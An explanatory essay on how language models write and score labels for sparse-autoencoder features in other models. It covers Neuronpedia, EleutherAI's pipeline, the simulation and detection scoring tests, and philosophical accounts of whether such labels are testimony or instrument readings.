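# Language-model explanations of neural network features as testimony from a fallible instrument

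## How language models label the features of other models

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the features of another model respond to. A feature is a number inside the network that changes from token to token as the model processes a text (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The feature fires when that number is not zero. A label is a short description of a feature. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 labeled a feature of a small model "legal terms and court case references". Language models now write most labels and usually grade them too.

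Anthropic researchers noted on the Transformer Circuits Thread in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. Someone who wants to know what went on inside the model during that transcript can't look up the evidence behind each one, so they read the labels and mostly have to take them on trust.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

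The obvious unit to label is the neuron. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a neuron is one entry in that list. Some neurons fire on one recognisable kind of text, but many fire in several unrelated contexts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and a short label for one will usually be incomplete or vague.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe a common hypothesis, called superposition, about why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that tracks more than 512 things in that space has to let their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable only if few of those things come up at once. If the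 hypothesis is right, the meaningful units are directions that run across many neurons, and a single neuron is a mixture of several.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network for recovering those directions. The version in Cunningham and colleagues' work takes an activation vector x from the model and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of c is one feature. Each row of the matrix M is that feature's direction, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x by adding up the directions in the amounts that c gives. Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small:

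‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total feature activation, weighted by α. It pushes most entries of c to zero, so a few features from a large dictionary account for each activation vector. The SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) had up to 262,000 features, of which typically fewer than 60 were non-zero at once.

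The formula does not reward features that people can name, so the claim that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons is an empirical one. Cunningham and colleagues supported it largely with automatic labels and their scores. Labels are therefore both the way people interpret SAEs and a good part of the evidence that SAEs are worth interpreting.

### One feature through the pipeline

Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, illustrate their procedure with a feature that fires on words about returning.

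The first step is to run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text, in batches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of features never fired on this sample. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, so the choice of corpus partly determines which features can get a label.

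The next step is to choose examples. For the feature in question, the snippets include "will contractively return", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The language model that writes the label, called the explainer, receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, and the choice of snippets affects the label considerably. For one feature, the strongest firings led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, while examples from the whole range of firing strengths led to a label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A second model sorted 93% of test texts correctly using the broader label and 74% using the narrower one. For another feature, the strongest firings worked better, giving a clear label about food and leftovers, with 89% correct. The mixed sample gave a muddled label about prepositions and articles that did barely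 better than guessing, at 54%.

Paulo and colleagues then prompted the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the prompt, delimiters mark the words on which the feature fires, and a list after each snippet gives the strength of firing on each word. The instructions tell the explainer to describe concisely what the examples have in common and to ignore uninformative ones. They also forbid a list of alternative interpretations, so any doubt the explainer's reasoning might have shown doesn't reach the reader. For the example feature, the explanation begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention returns, reversals and shifts of position or state. The feature fires on all 40 snippets. The prompt includes no near misses, so the explainer has to guess where the pattern stops.

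The last step tests the label on texts that the explainer did not see. A scorer, also a language model, receives the label and a handful of new snippets and judges which ones make the feature fire. The illustration uses five snippets: "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was", "game species were driven", a mention of a baritone, and "except for students entering". The scorer answers yes for the first three and no for the other two. The full test uses 100 snippets on which the feature fires and 100 on which it does not, and the score is based on how well the scorer's answers agree with the recorded firings. In other versions, the scorer judges single tokens or the strength of firing. The two negatives in the illustration are easy, so a much vaguer label, such as "movement or change", might well have sorted the five snippets the same way.

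### From GPT-2's neurons to a public directory

Automatic description of network units began with vision models. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer to study GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave the explainer the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. The scorer then predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, with a maximum of 1.

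OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. The company said that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores were also lower when the model being labeled was larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

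Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features within the year. Their paper lists the labels for the first five features in one dictionary, which are a fair sample of what the method produced at the time because the choice was arbitrary. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one about the number 5, with some names and nouns, scored 0.57. "Parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and the legal label quoted at the start scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the feature's actual activations. SAE features still scored higher than neurons on average, though the advantage had almost vanished by the model's final layer.

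In 2024, EleutherAI released an open-source library that lowered the cost of labelling features. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The library grew into delphi, which Paulo and colleagues released with their paper, along with labels for several large SAEs.

Those labels went to Neuronpedia, a public website that has become the standard place to look up features. The site started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code. By October 2026, its front page offered a search of more than 50 million features and other vectors. Its collections covered Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced another 8.6 million neurons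 for nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

The site's main explainer used to follow the 2023 OpenAI design. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025), the site's founder, introduced a replacement that also receives the output tokens the feature most promotes and the tokens that come directly after its strongest firings. For one feature, the old explainer gave a mix of locations, political words and code, and the new one gave "cities". For another, the old explainer gave "citation numbers" and the new one gave "say 8", because an 8 followed the strongest firing in every example. Lin adds that the tokens this feature promoted had nothing to do with the number 8. The label therefore reads as a claim about what the feature makes the model write, but the evidence for it concerns only which texts the feature fires on.

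Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that the site replaced many of its Gemma 2 labels in November 2025, using another explainer for models that reason before answering. According to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the page for one such explainer, the prompt contains 24 tokens around each strongest firing and the ten most promoted output tokens. The explainer model is often Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. Its recent labels for Gemma 3 27B include "browser developer tools", beside a snippet on that subject, and "study what", beside the name of a restaurant in Modena. A more visible failure occurred with a feature of Gemma 4 31B, for which Neuronpedia stores many hundreds of words of the explainer's working notes in place of a label. The notes discuss candidates such as "identifying term completions" and break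 off mid-sentence before reaching an answer.

A fluent wrong label is harder to spot than that failure, which a reader can see at once, and the directory often has no score to help. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for stored results of one common scoring test and found large numbers of them for only one SAE, on GPT-2 Small. Of the first 1,200 features of a Gemma 2 SAE, 12 had stored results.

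A newer kind of explainer works without example texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) took a model that turns activation vectors into text and gave it SAE directions instead. It produced passable labels for some features, and they say they have no idea why. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to write a label from a feature's direction alone. They trained on up to 48,000 of Neuronpedia's labels per SAE, after filtering they considered necessary because the labels vary substantially in reliability. On features outside the training set, their best model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set. This agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct because, as Meng and colleagues warn, a model trained on Neuronpedia's labels can also learn their mistakes.

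### Five claims a reader may draw from a label

A label is a noun phrase, and by itself it asserts nothing. The reader supplies the assertion. There are at least five candidates, here in rising order of how much they commit the reader to:

1. The feature fires on the examples shown, and the label describes them.
2. The label predicts where the feature fires on new text.
3. The label singles out this feature from others that fire on similar text.
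4. The feature is there because of something the model learned in training.
5. The model uses the feature to produce its output.

A label can describe a feature's examples accurately without predicting when the feature will fire on new text, distinguishing it from other features or showing whether the model uses it. Cunningham and colleagues studied by hand a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes. "Apostrophes" is a fair description of the examples, but it is too broad as a prediction about new text because many apostrophes don't activate the feature. The label also fits two other features, one that fires on apostrophes in words like "I'll" and one that fires on them in words like "don't". To find out whether the model used the feature, Cunningham and colleagues had to remove it from the activations and observe the output. Removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of "s" as the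 next token, as one would expect if the model relies on the feature for possessives and for words like "let's".

The standard pipeline includes no such experiment, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. In its example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences, and it would get the same label either way. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail badly on text unlike the test set. The pipeline also has trouble telling similar features apart. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so randomly chosen passages where a feature doesn't fire rarely come close to the label's subject, and a label can pass without being specific.

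A feature that an SAE finds may not be one the model learned. An SAE extracts whatever regularities its input contains, and some of those could come from the text rather than the model's training. Chen cites work in which SAEs built on transformers with random weights scored well on the usual metrics.

"The model has a feature for apostrophes" can mean that the word "apostrophes" predicts when some unit fires, that one particular unit fits that description, that training gave the model a representation of apostrophes, or that the model acts on such a representation. Someone who has checked only the first of these could easily write the sentence, and a reader could take it as a finding about how the model works.

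A claim in the list doesn't necessarily include the ones before it. Paulo and colleagues describe what they call an output feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model write words to do with reputation. Its effect on the output is easy to state, but no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Its label scored 0.6 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, so a reader who went by the score alone would probably have rejected the label.

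## Is a label testimony or an instrument reading?

Someone who reads the label "browser developer tools" and comes to believe that the feature fires on text about developer tools, without looking at the activations, has relied on a source. Philosophers who study knowledge usually treat such sources as either speakers or instruments. Speakers give testimony, and many philosophers think a hearer may believe it partly because the speaker is answerable for it. An instrument gives a reading, which a user may believe only because readings of that kind correlate with the facts. A label is made of words, like testimony, but it is produced by a machine, like a reading.

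Nobody appears to have applied the theory of testimony to feature labels, so applying it here is an analogy. The closest attempt is *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), which examines two models trained together. One turns an activation vector into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good rebuild shows only that the description carries enough information to pick out the activation, which a false description could also do. They worry that a regulator will take such a description as testimony, or take its absence as exoneration. Feature labels face a somewhat better test, because the usual labelling pipeline doesn't train the explainer and the scorer together, which makes a private code between them less likely.

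### Taking a speaker's word

Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing what someone tells them. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, state the reductionist view, which its supporters trace to David Hume, as two conditions: the hearer has positive reasons, from sources other than testimony, to think the speaker reliable, and has no evidence that the statement is false or improbable. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, drop the first condition. They hold that a person's word is itself a reason for belief, and that hearers may accept it unless they have evidence against it.

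Hardly anyone has checked the reliability of most of the people they have learned from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* raises the question of whether perception, memory and ordinary inference could ever supply enough evidence that those people are reliable. If not, reductionism implies that much ordinary knowledge is unjustified. Anti-reductionism avoids this problem but seems to license gullibility.

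Some anti-reductionists answer the charge of gullibility by explaining where the default trust comes from. According to the assurance view, a speaker who tells you something guarantees its truth, and this guarantee entitles you to believe it, though it isn't evidence. Paul Faulkner, whose theory Álvarez and Espinosa discuss, appeals to a kind of trust in which the hearer expects the speaker to be honest because the hearer depends on them. Speakers who break that trust lose their reputation and many of its benefits.

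None of this applies to an explainer. Llama 3.1 70B guarantees nothing when it writes a label, and it has no reputation to lose if the label is wrong. Meta does have a reputation, but it has never seen the label. A default of trusting what we are told might still extend to machines if it doesn't depend on guarantees. It wouldn't help much with labels, though, because anti-reductionists agree that the default lapses when the hearer has reason for doubt. A reader who knows how poorly most of OpenAI's first labels scored has such a reason, and so needs the positive evidence about the explainer that reductionism requires, whichever theory of testimony is correct.

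### Reading an instrument

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) summarises Ernest Sosa's account of belief based on instruments, which also has two conditions. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. Seeing the instrument produce good results many times would be such a basis, and so would hearing from others that it works. Most people who look up labels have only the second kind of basis, and they heard that the method works from people who were themselves relying on scores.

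Sanford Goldberg defines instrument-based belief in much the same way, as belief that someone forms by relying on an instrument's output. Goldberg distinguishes this from relying on a person because only a person can be fully assessed under epistemic norms, so only a person can be at fault for telling you something without good grounds. A thermometer can be defective, but any blame for a bad reading belongs to whoever made the thermometer or trusted it.

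Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object to Sosa that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so a strict demand for reliability would rule out every belief based on one. Iizuka replies that users interpret readings. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally concludes that it is about five to two, and a small error does not affect that belief. Someone who always keeps a clock ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it, even though the clock is always wrong. Iizuka therefore replaces reliability with stability, meaning the output varies with the facts in some constant way. The user then needs a good reason to believe the output is stable and a reliable way of turning it into a belief.

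Speakers can be interpreted this way too. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and sincerely calls the sky yellow. A researcher who has studied him long enough can learn from his words that the sky is blue. So Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the recipient takes the output, whatever the source is made of. The recipient regards the source as a testifier if they believe exactly what the words state, and as an instrument if they treat the words as a regular effect and infer the cause.

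Knowing an explainer's habits can help a reader interpret its labels. Taken literally, the Neuronpedia label "say 8" is a claim about the model's output that the evidence doesn't support. But a reader who knows that this explainer tends to write "say X" when the same token follows every strong firing can read the label as "an 8 came next in the examples", which is true. This doesn't help with the label "study what", which appears alongside the name of a restaurant in Modena, because no known habit of the explainer connects those words to the text.

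Reading labels this way requires knowing which explainer wrote them, since a replacement may have different quirks. The approach is more practical with machines than with people, for reasons Iizuka gives about chatbots. Users can ask a machine the same question many times with small changes, which would be rude to do to a person, and they can share what they learn about its quirks. One explainer with one prompt may label millions of features, so documenting a quirk once could help many readers.

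Iizuka also has a small model of readers who do take outputs at face value but screen them first. Suppose that a source is right 60% of the time, and that the reader correctly tells true outputs from false ones 90% of the time and ignores those that seem false. The share of the reader's resulting beliefs that are true is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

If the reader can only guess, the share stays at 0.6. How well a reader can screen labels depends on the claim. A careful reader can catch a description that doesn't fit the snippets displayed beside it. But the snippets don't show whether the model uses the feature, so on that question the reader is close to guessing.

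### Words without a speaker

Several philosophers think that machines that produce language fit neither category, testimony or instrument reading. Freiman first proposed a third category, technology-based belief, for natural-language content from a nonhuman source. Iizuka objects that this proposal doesn't explain when such a belief is justified. Freiman (2024) then introduced "AI-testimony", with three conditions: the content is propositional, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and the recipient experiences it much as they would a human's words. A label meets the second condition if no one has picked it out by hand, but as it stands it fails the first, because a word like "cities" is not a proposition.

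Bell (2026), in the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, gives a looser version of Freiman's first condition, which requires only that the reader can infer a proposition from the output. Labels then qualify, but readers can infer at least five different propositions from one label, and the definition doesn't specify which of them the label gives any reason to believe. Bell makes a similar objection to new categories in general, which is that they don't resolve the hard questions about reliance and they draw lines in odd places. For example, a student might generate several essays with language models and hand in the best, and a professor who realizes this could still learn something from it. Because a human chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony. By that standard, a label would change its status when a researcher selected it for a paper. Weng Hong (2026),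 in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, argues instead that AI can give testimony without any intermediate category.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) takes the most demanding position. It starts from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment, which others may ask you to defend. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be responsible for what they do. If asserting something requires being responsible for doing so, machines can't assert anything. Brandom's example is a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. An observer may infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two occur together. But the parrot, in Brandom's words, is "functioning at most as a measuring instrument, labelling, not describing". A person who calls a thing red is also committed to its being coloured and not green, and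 a listener can hold them to that.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output justifies a belief only when some human vouches for it. They think we overlook this because somebody has usually vouched for a machine well before we use it. That person doesn't have to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgment and have watched the machine perform well over time. They can't pass the responsibility on to the machine, though, since citing its output may excuse them for making a claim but doesn't justify the claim.

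It is often unclear who vouches for a label. If researchers publish a paper stating that a model has a feature for deception, they have made an assertion, and readers can reasonably ask for their grounds. When a directory displays labels for tens of millions of features, it isn't obvious that its staff have asserted any of them, and they couldn't have checked more than a tiny fraction. The reader then sees what looks like someone's considered description, but no one stands behind it. People may be quick to overlook this. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that our everyday dealings with AI outputs already work like exchanges of testimony, whatever we say in theory. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes language models as inheriting the artefacts of testimonial practice without the standing of a testifier, and this description fits labels well.

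Sparrow and Flenady's requirement seems too strong for the weaker claims about a feature. They grant that an observer can track a machine's outputs, find that they correlate with some phenomenon, and form beliefs on that basis. A researcher who has tested an explainer on a few hundred features doesn't need anyone else to vouch for its next label, if the claim is only about which texts the feature fires on. In practice this comes close to Sosa's second condition. The two accounts differ in what else the reader may infer. A human expert who called something "the apostrophe feature" could be asked whether other features do the same job and whether the model uses this one, but a reader can't infer either from a correlation between labels and firings.

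Bell proposes leaving the definitions alone and asking what we would want to know if the machine were a human testifier. Bell calls this modelling, and borrows conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The machine and the testifier must be observably alike in some respects, the property in question must depend on those respects, and no known difference may interfere. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree. These checks don't depend on the experts' inner lives, so they carry over to AI systems.

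If a label is testimony, the explainer is like a hired annotator who looks at 40 snippets and writes down what they have in common. We would ask what the annotator had seen, how often their earlier descriptions held up and whether a second annotator agreed. The same questions apply to an explainer, and the first is the easiest to answer because the prompts are often public. The analogy fails in two ways. An unsure annotator would probably say so, but the EleutherAI prompt forbids listing alternatives, so a label's confident wording is little reason to trust it. Agreement between language models is also less persuasive than agreement between annotators, who learned about the world separately, because models from different companies have trained on much of the same text.

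Šekrst (2026) gives a more precise test in *Who Put the I in AI?*, which discusses chatbots' statements about their own consciousness. The test takes two conditions from the literature on testimony and information. A statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the right thing and depends on the state it reports. For example, a speaker's remark about the weather is evidence about the weather because the weather is one of the reasons they made it.

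The dependence condition gives different results for the five claims about a feature that a reader may draw from a label. If the feature had fired on different snippets, the explainer would have seen those instead and probably written a different label, so the label is evidence about the examples and, less directly, about similar new text. But the label would have been the same if a dozen other features had fired on nearly the same snippets, if the pattern had come from the text rather than from anything the model learned, or if the model had ignored the feature. An explainer that sees only examples of firing, however good, therefore gives no evidence on those three points. One that also sees the tokens a feature promotes gets some information about the feature's effects, though the "say 8" case shows that the label may not reflect it.

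Identifying which feature a label refers to is less of a problem, because the pipeline files each label under the feature whose snippets went into the prompt. But an SAE feature is part of the SAE, so its label describes the model only to the extent that the SAE is faithful to the model.

### Whose track record?

The most defensible approach, then, is to treat a label as the output of an instrument that produces words, and to ask for evidence that the instrument is reliable or stable. That evidence is a track record over some class of cases, and any label belongs to many classes. The label "browser developer tools", for example, belongs with labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labels from one particular prompt, labels for one layer of Gemma 3 27B, and labels for features that fire on technical vocabulary. The success rate may differ in each class. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class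 problem, and John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century. Epistemologists face it too when they define justification by the reliability of a process, because any single belief results from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow.

For labels, the choice of class makes a large difference. Showing the explainer examples from the whole range of firing strengths, instead of only the strongest, improved the label for EleutherAI's feature about buffers but worsened the one for its feature about food. So the class of labels from one explainer with one way of choosing examples is still mixed, and its average could mislead a reader about either feature. The layer also matters, since the advantage of SAE features over neurons in Cunningham and colleagues' study depended on it.

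Narrower classes are more relevant, but they contain fewer cases. Chen found stored scores for 12 features of a Gemma 2 SAE. If those 12 were a random sample and half of their labels had passed some test, the standard error of the estimated pass rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12), or about 14 percentage points. If the 12 were split evenly between two types of feature, the standard error would rise to about 20 points for each type. The narrowest class contains only this label for this feature, so the only track record is the label's own score.

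No formula picks the right reference class. A sensible approach is to divide cases by whatever is known to change the error rate, such as how the examples were chosen, and to stop when the groups get too small. The class also has to match the kind of claim being judged, because a 90% success rate at describing snippets doesn't show how often labels are right about what the model uses.

### Checking an explainer without the answers

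A track record also requires knowing which of the earlier labels were right. The sociologist Harry Collins described this difficulty in the 1980s, in a study of the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, and other groups then built detectors and found nothing. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether there were any waves strong enough for it to register, which they couldn't find out without a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and argued that experiments alone could not have ended the dispute.

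Explainers seem to face much the same regress as the detector, with the correct label in place of the waves. To test whether an explainer is good, we need features with known labels, but we usually get labels from an explainer.

Researchers can check a label's predictions of where a feature fires against the activations they record when they run the model. But in the pipeline, the scorer must first turn a phrase such as "movement or change" into predictions. A low score may therefore come from a bad label, a bad scorer or a feature that no short phrase describes, and the score doesn't show which. A high score can also mislead if the explainer and the scorer share a mistake.

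Physicists calibrate detectors with artificial signals, and researchers can similarly test explainers on features whose meaning they already know. Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial signal resembles the real one in the ways that matter. Testing explainers on artificial features relies on the same assumption, and those features are likely to be tidier than the ones an SAE finds.

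Claims about what the model uses need to be tested by intervention. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and a feature associated with Texas became active while it processed the question. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The result didn't depend on accepting the Texas label beforehand, and a wrong label would probably have led to a failed prediction. Šekrst and Geld add that such work takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, which is why it has not replaced labels.

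A track record built without such checks is no evidence that a source is reliable. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) describes how easy it is to build one. Suppose that a source's word is enough to justify believing each thing it reports. Then, for every report, you are justified in believing both that the source made it and that it is true. A few hundred of these pairs look like a perfect record, even though you haven't checked any of the reports. A reader who browses a directory and finds the labels plausible is doing something similar, unless they compare the labels with the snippets. So is a developer who judges a new explainer mainly by its agreement with an old one's labels.

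### What a positive report is worth

Probability theory can show how much a source's reports should change a reader's beliefs when the source's reliability is uncertain. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) built a model that suits this case in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They assume, for simplicity, that an instrument is either fully reliable, reporting positively exactly when the thing it tests for is present, or a randomiser whose reports have no connection with the facts. The user doesn't know which kind they have.

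For labels, let the hypothesis be that a certain label predicts where its feature fires on new text. The source is a scoring procedure, and a positive report is a pass. (The mere existence of a label wouldn't do as a report, because the explainer has to write something for nearly every feature.) The model needs three numbers:

- h, the probability that the label is right before anyone has scored it
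- r, the probability that the source is reliable
- a, the probability that an unreliable source reports positively anyway

If the label is right, a positive report can come about in two ways. Either the source is reliable, with probability r, or it is unreliable and passes the label regardless, with probability a(1 − r). If the label is wrong, only the second way remains. So

P(pass | right) = r + a(1 − r)
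P(pass | wrong) = a(1 − r)

Bayes' theorem weights the two cases by h and 1 − h. The probability that the label is right, given a pass, is

h(r + a(1 − r)) / [h(r + a(1 − r)) + (1 − h)a(1 − r)]

and the denominator simplifies, giving

h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

The numbers here and below are only illustrative. If h = 0.3, r = 0.5, and an unreliable source would pass 80% of labels (a = 0.8), the result is 0.27/0.55, or 0.49. If it would pass only 20%, the result is 0.18/0.25, or 0.72. The reader's confidence in the source is 50% in both cases, but a pass leaves them undecided about the label in the first and fairly confident in the second. So the reader needs to know both how likely a scoring test is to be sound and how often a worthless test of that kind would pass a label. For real scoring tests, that pass rate has to be measured by experiment.

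A pass also changes how reliable the reader should think the source is. The probability that the source is reliable, given a pass, is hr / (hr + a(1 − r)). With a = 0.2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With a = 0.8, it falls to 0.27, because a reliable source would pass only the 30% of labels that are right, while the randomiser would pass 80%.

Now suppose that a second positive report comes in. If both come from one source, they stand or fall together, and an unreliable source must have passed the label twice by chance. That replaces a with a² in the formula. If they come from two independent sources, each with its own chance of being reliable, the two probabilities of a pass given above are each squared before Bayes' theorem is applied. With h = 0.3 throughout:

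| r | a | After one pass | After a second from the same source | After a second from an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

In the first row, a second report from the same source adds almost nothing, while one from an independent source adds a good deal. In the last row, the second report from the same source adds more. Bovens and Hartmann prove that independent sources do better exactly when 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is positive, and for r = a = 0.2 it is negative. A randomiser that strict would rarely pass the same label twice, so two passes make it likely that the source, which the reader initially distrusted, is reliable. A report from an independent source gives less direct reassurance about the first. Repeating a strict test can therefore be more useful than finding a second one,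 though this is hardly ever true of a lenient test.

Bovens and Hartmann also consider two reports from one source on different consequences of a hypothesis. A second positive report can lower the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has prior probability h = 0.3, the source is reliable with probability r = 0.2, and an unreliable source reports positively with probability a = 0.9 whatever the truth. Each consequence has probability p = 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and q = 0.1 if it is false. The probability of the hypothesis is then 0.317 after one positive report and 0.310 after two. The drop is tiny, but the reason for it applies to labels. The consequences are weak tests of the hypothesis, and repeated positive reports of unlikely things start to suggest that the source would report positively regardless of what is true.

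The basic model assumes that the source's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. That is doubtful for labels, because language models may do well on features with a clear meaning and guess at the rest. Suppose that the source is reliable with probability 0.8 when the label is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. With h = 0.3, the average is 0.38. At a = 0.8, one pass raises the probability that the label is right to 0.39, compared with 0.43 if the source's reliability were 0.38 in both cases. The figure is lower because the source is usually unreliable when the label is wrong, and an unreliable source passes most labels.

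Claveau points out in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the model treats unreliable sources as randomisers and covers only sources that are fully dependent or fully independent. Both limitations are serious for language models. Two scorers from different companies are partly dependent, so in the first row of the table a second pass from the other company's scorer would probably leave the reader between 0.52 and 0.68. A bad scorer is also unlikely to answer at random. It may favour broad labels every time, and it will tend to repeat its earlier answers when given the same label and the same passages. If it repeats them exactly, an unreliable scorer that has passed a label once will always pass it again, so the a² in the formula goes back to a and the reader's probability stays at 0.49 however many times the label passes.

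## What simulation, detection and fuzzing scores measure

The passages in a scoring test and the formula that turns the scorer's answers into a number both affect how often the test passes bad labels. The common tests differ in both. In Paulo and colleagues' study, one label about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 for fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation.

### Simulation: a correlation across tokens

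Simulation is the token-by-token test that OpenAI used in 2023, and its score is a Pearson correlation. If aᵢ is the feature's activation on token i, sᵢ is the scorer's prediction, and ā and s̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where the sums run over all tokens of all passages together. Predictions that rise and fall exactly with the activations give 1, and unrelated predictions give about 0.

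Suppose a test consists of two four-word passages, "We went back home" and "The soup was cold". The feature fires on "back" with strength 6 and on "home" with strength 2. Given the label "words about returning", the scorer predicts 8 for "back" and 0 for everything else. The actual and predicted strengths both average 1, the numerator is 40, and the two sums in the denominator are 32 and 56, so r = 40/√(32 × 56) = 0.94. If the scorer had put its 8 on "went" instead, r would be −0.19, even though "went" is in the right passage and right next to "back".

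The score is much less sensitive to the strength of firing. As Chen points out, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change r, so only relative strength counts. Even that counts for little when most tokens are silent. Suppose the scorer predicts 1 on exactly the tokens where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere. If the feature fires on a share f of tokens, and κ is the standard deviation of its firing strengths divided by their mean, then

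r = √[(1 − f) / (1 − f + κ²)]

Chen derives this formula for a different yes-or-no rule, but the algebra is the same. For a rare feature with κ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.89. So a label can earn a very good simulation score without describing what makes the feature fire strongly.

A scorer can also earn credit for recognising the right passage. In the example, predicting 1 for every word of the first passage and 0 for every word of the second gives r = 0.5, with no information about which word matters. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

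r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

In this formula, r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is that share for the predictions. When the scorer correctly picked out "back", differences between passages contributed 0.19 of its 0.94 score. A scorer with no information about individual tokens can score as high as η, which is 0.5 in this example.

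### Detection and fuzzing: sorting passages

Simulation is expensive. By Paulo and colleagues' estimate, scoring one feature on 100 passages takes about 105,000 input tokens, compared with 17,000 for detection. A detection test asks only whether each passage makes the feature fire somewhere. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

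In its first version of the test, EleutherAI used 50 passages where the feature fired and 20 where it didn't. If a scorer accepts 45 of the 50 and rejects 16 of the 20, its balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%. A scorer that accepted everything would be right on 50 of the 70 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Not every test makes this correction. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, uses 14 passages for each feature: two with the strongest firings, two drawn with a preference for strong firing, and ten drawn at random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the score as the number of correct answers divided by 14. If the feature fires on none of the ten random passages, as is usually the case for a rare feature, a judge that rejects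 every passage scores 10/14, or 0.71. A reader who assumes that guessing scores 0.5 would consider 0.71 a respectable result.

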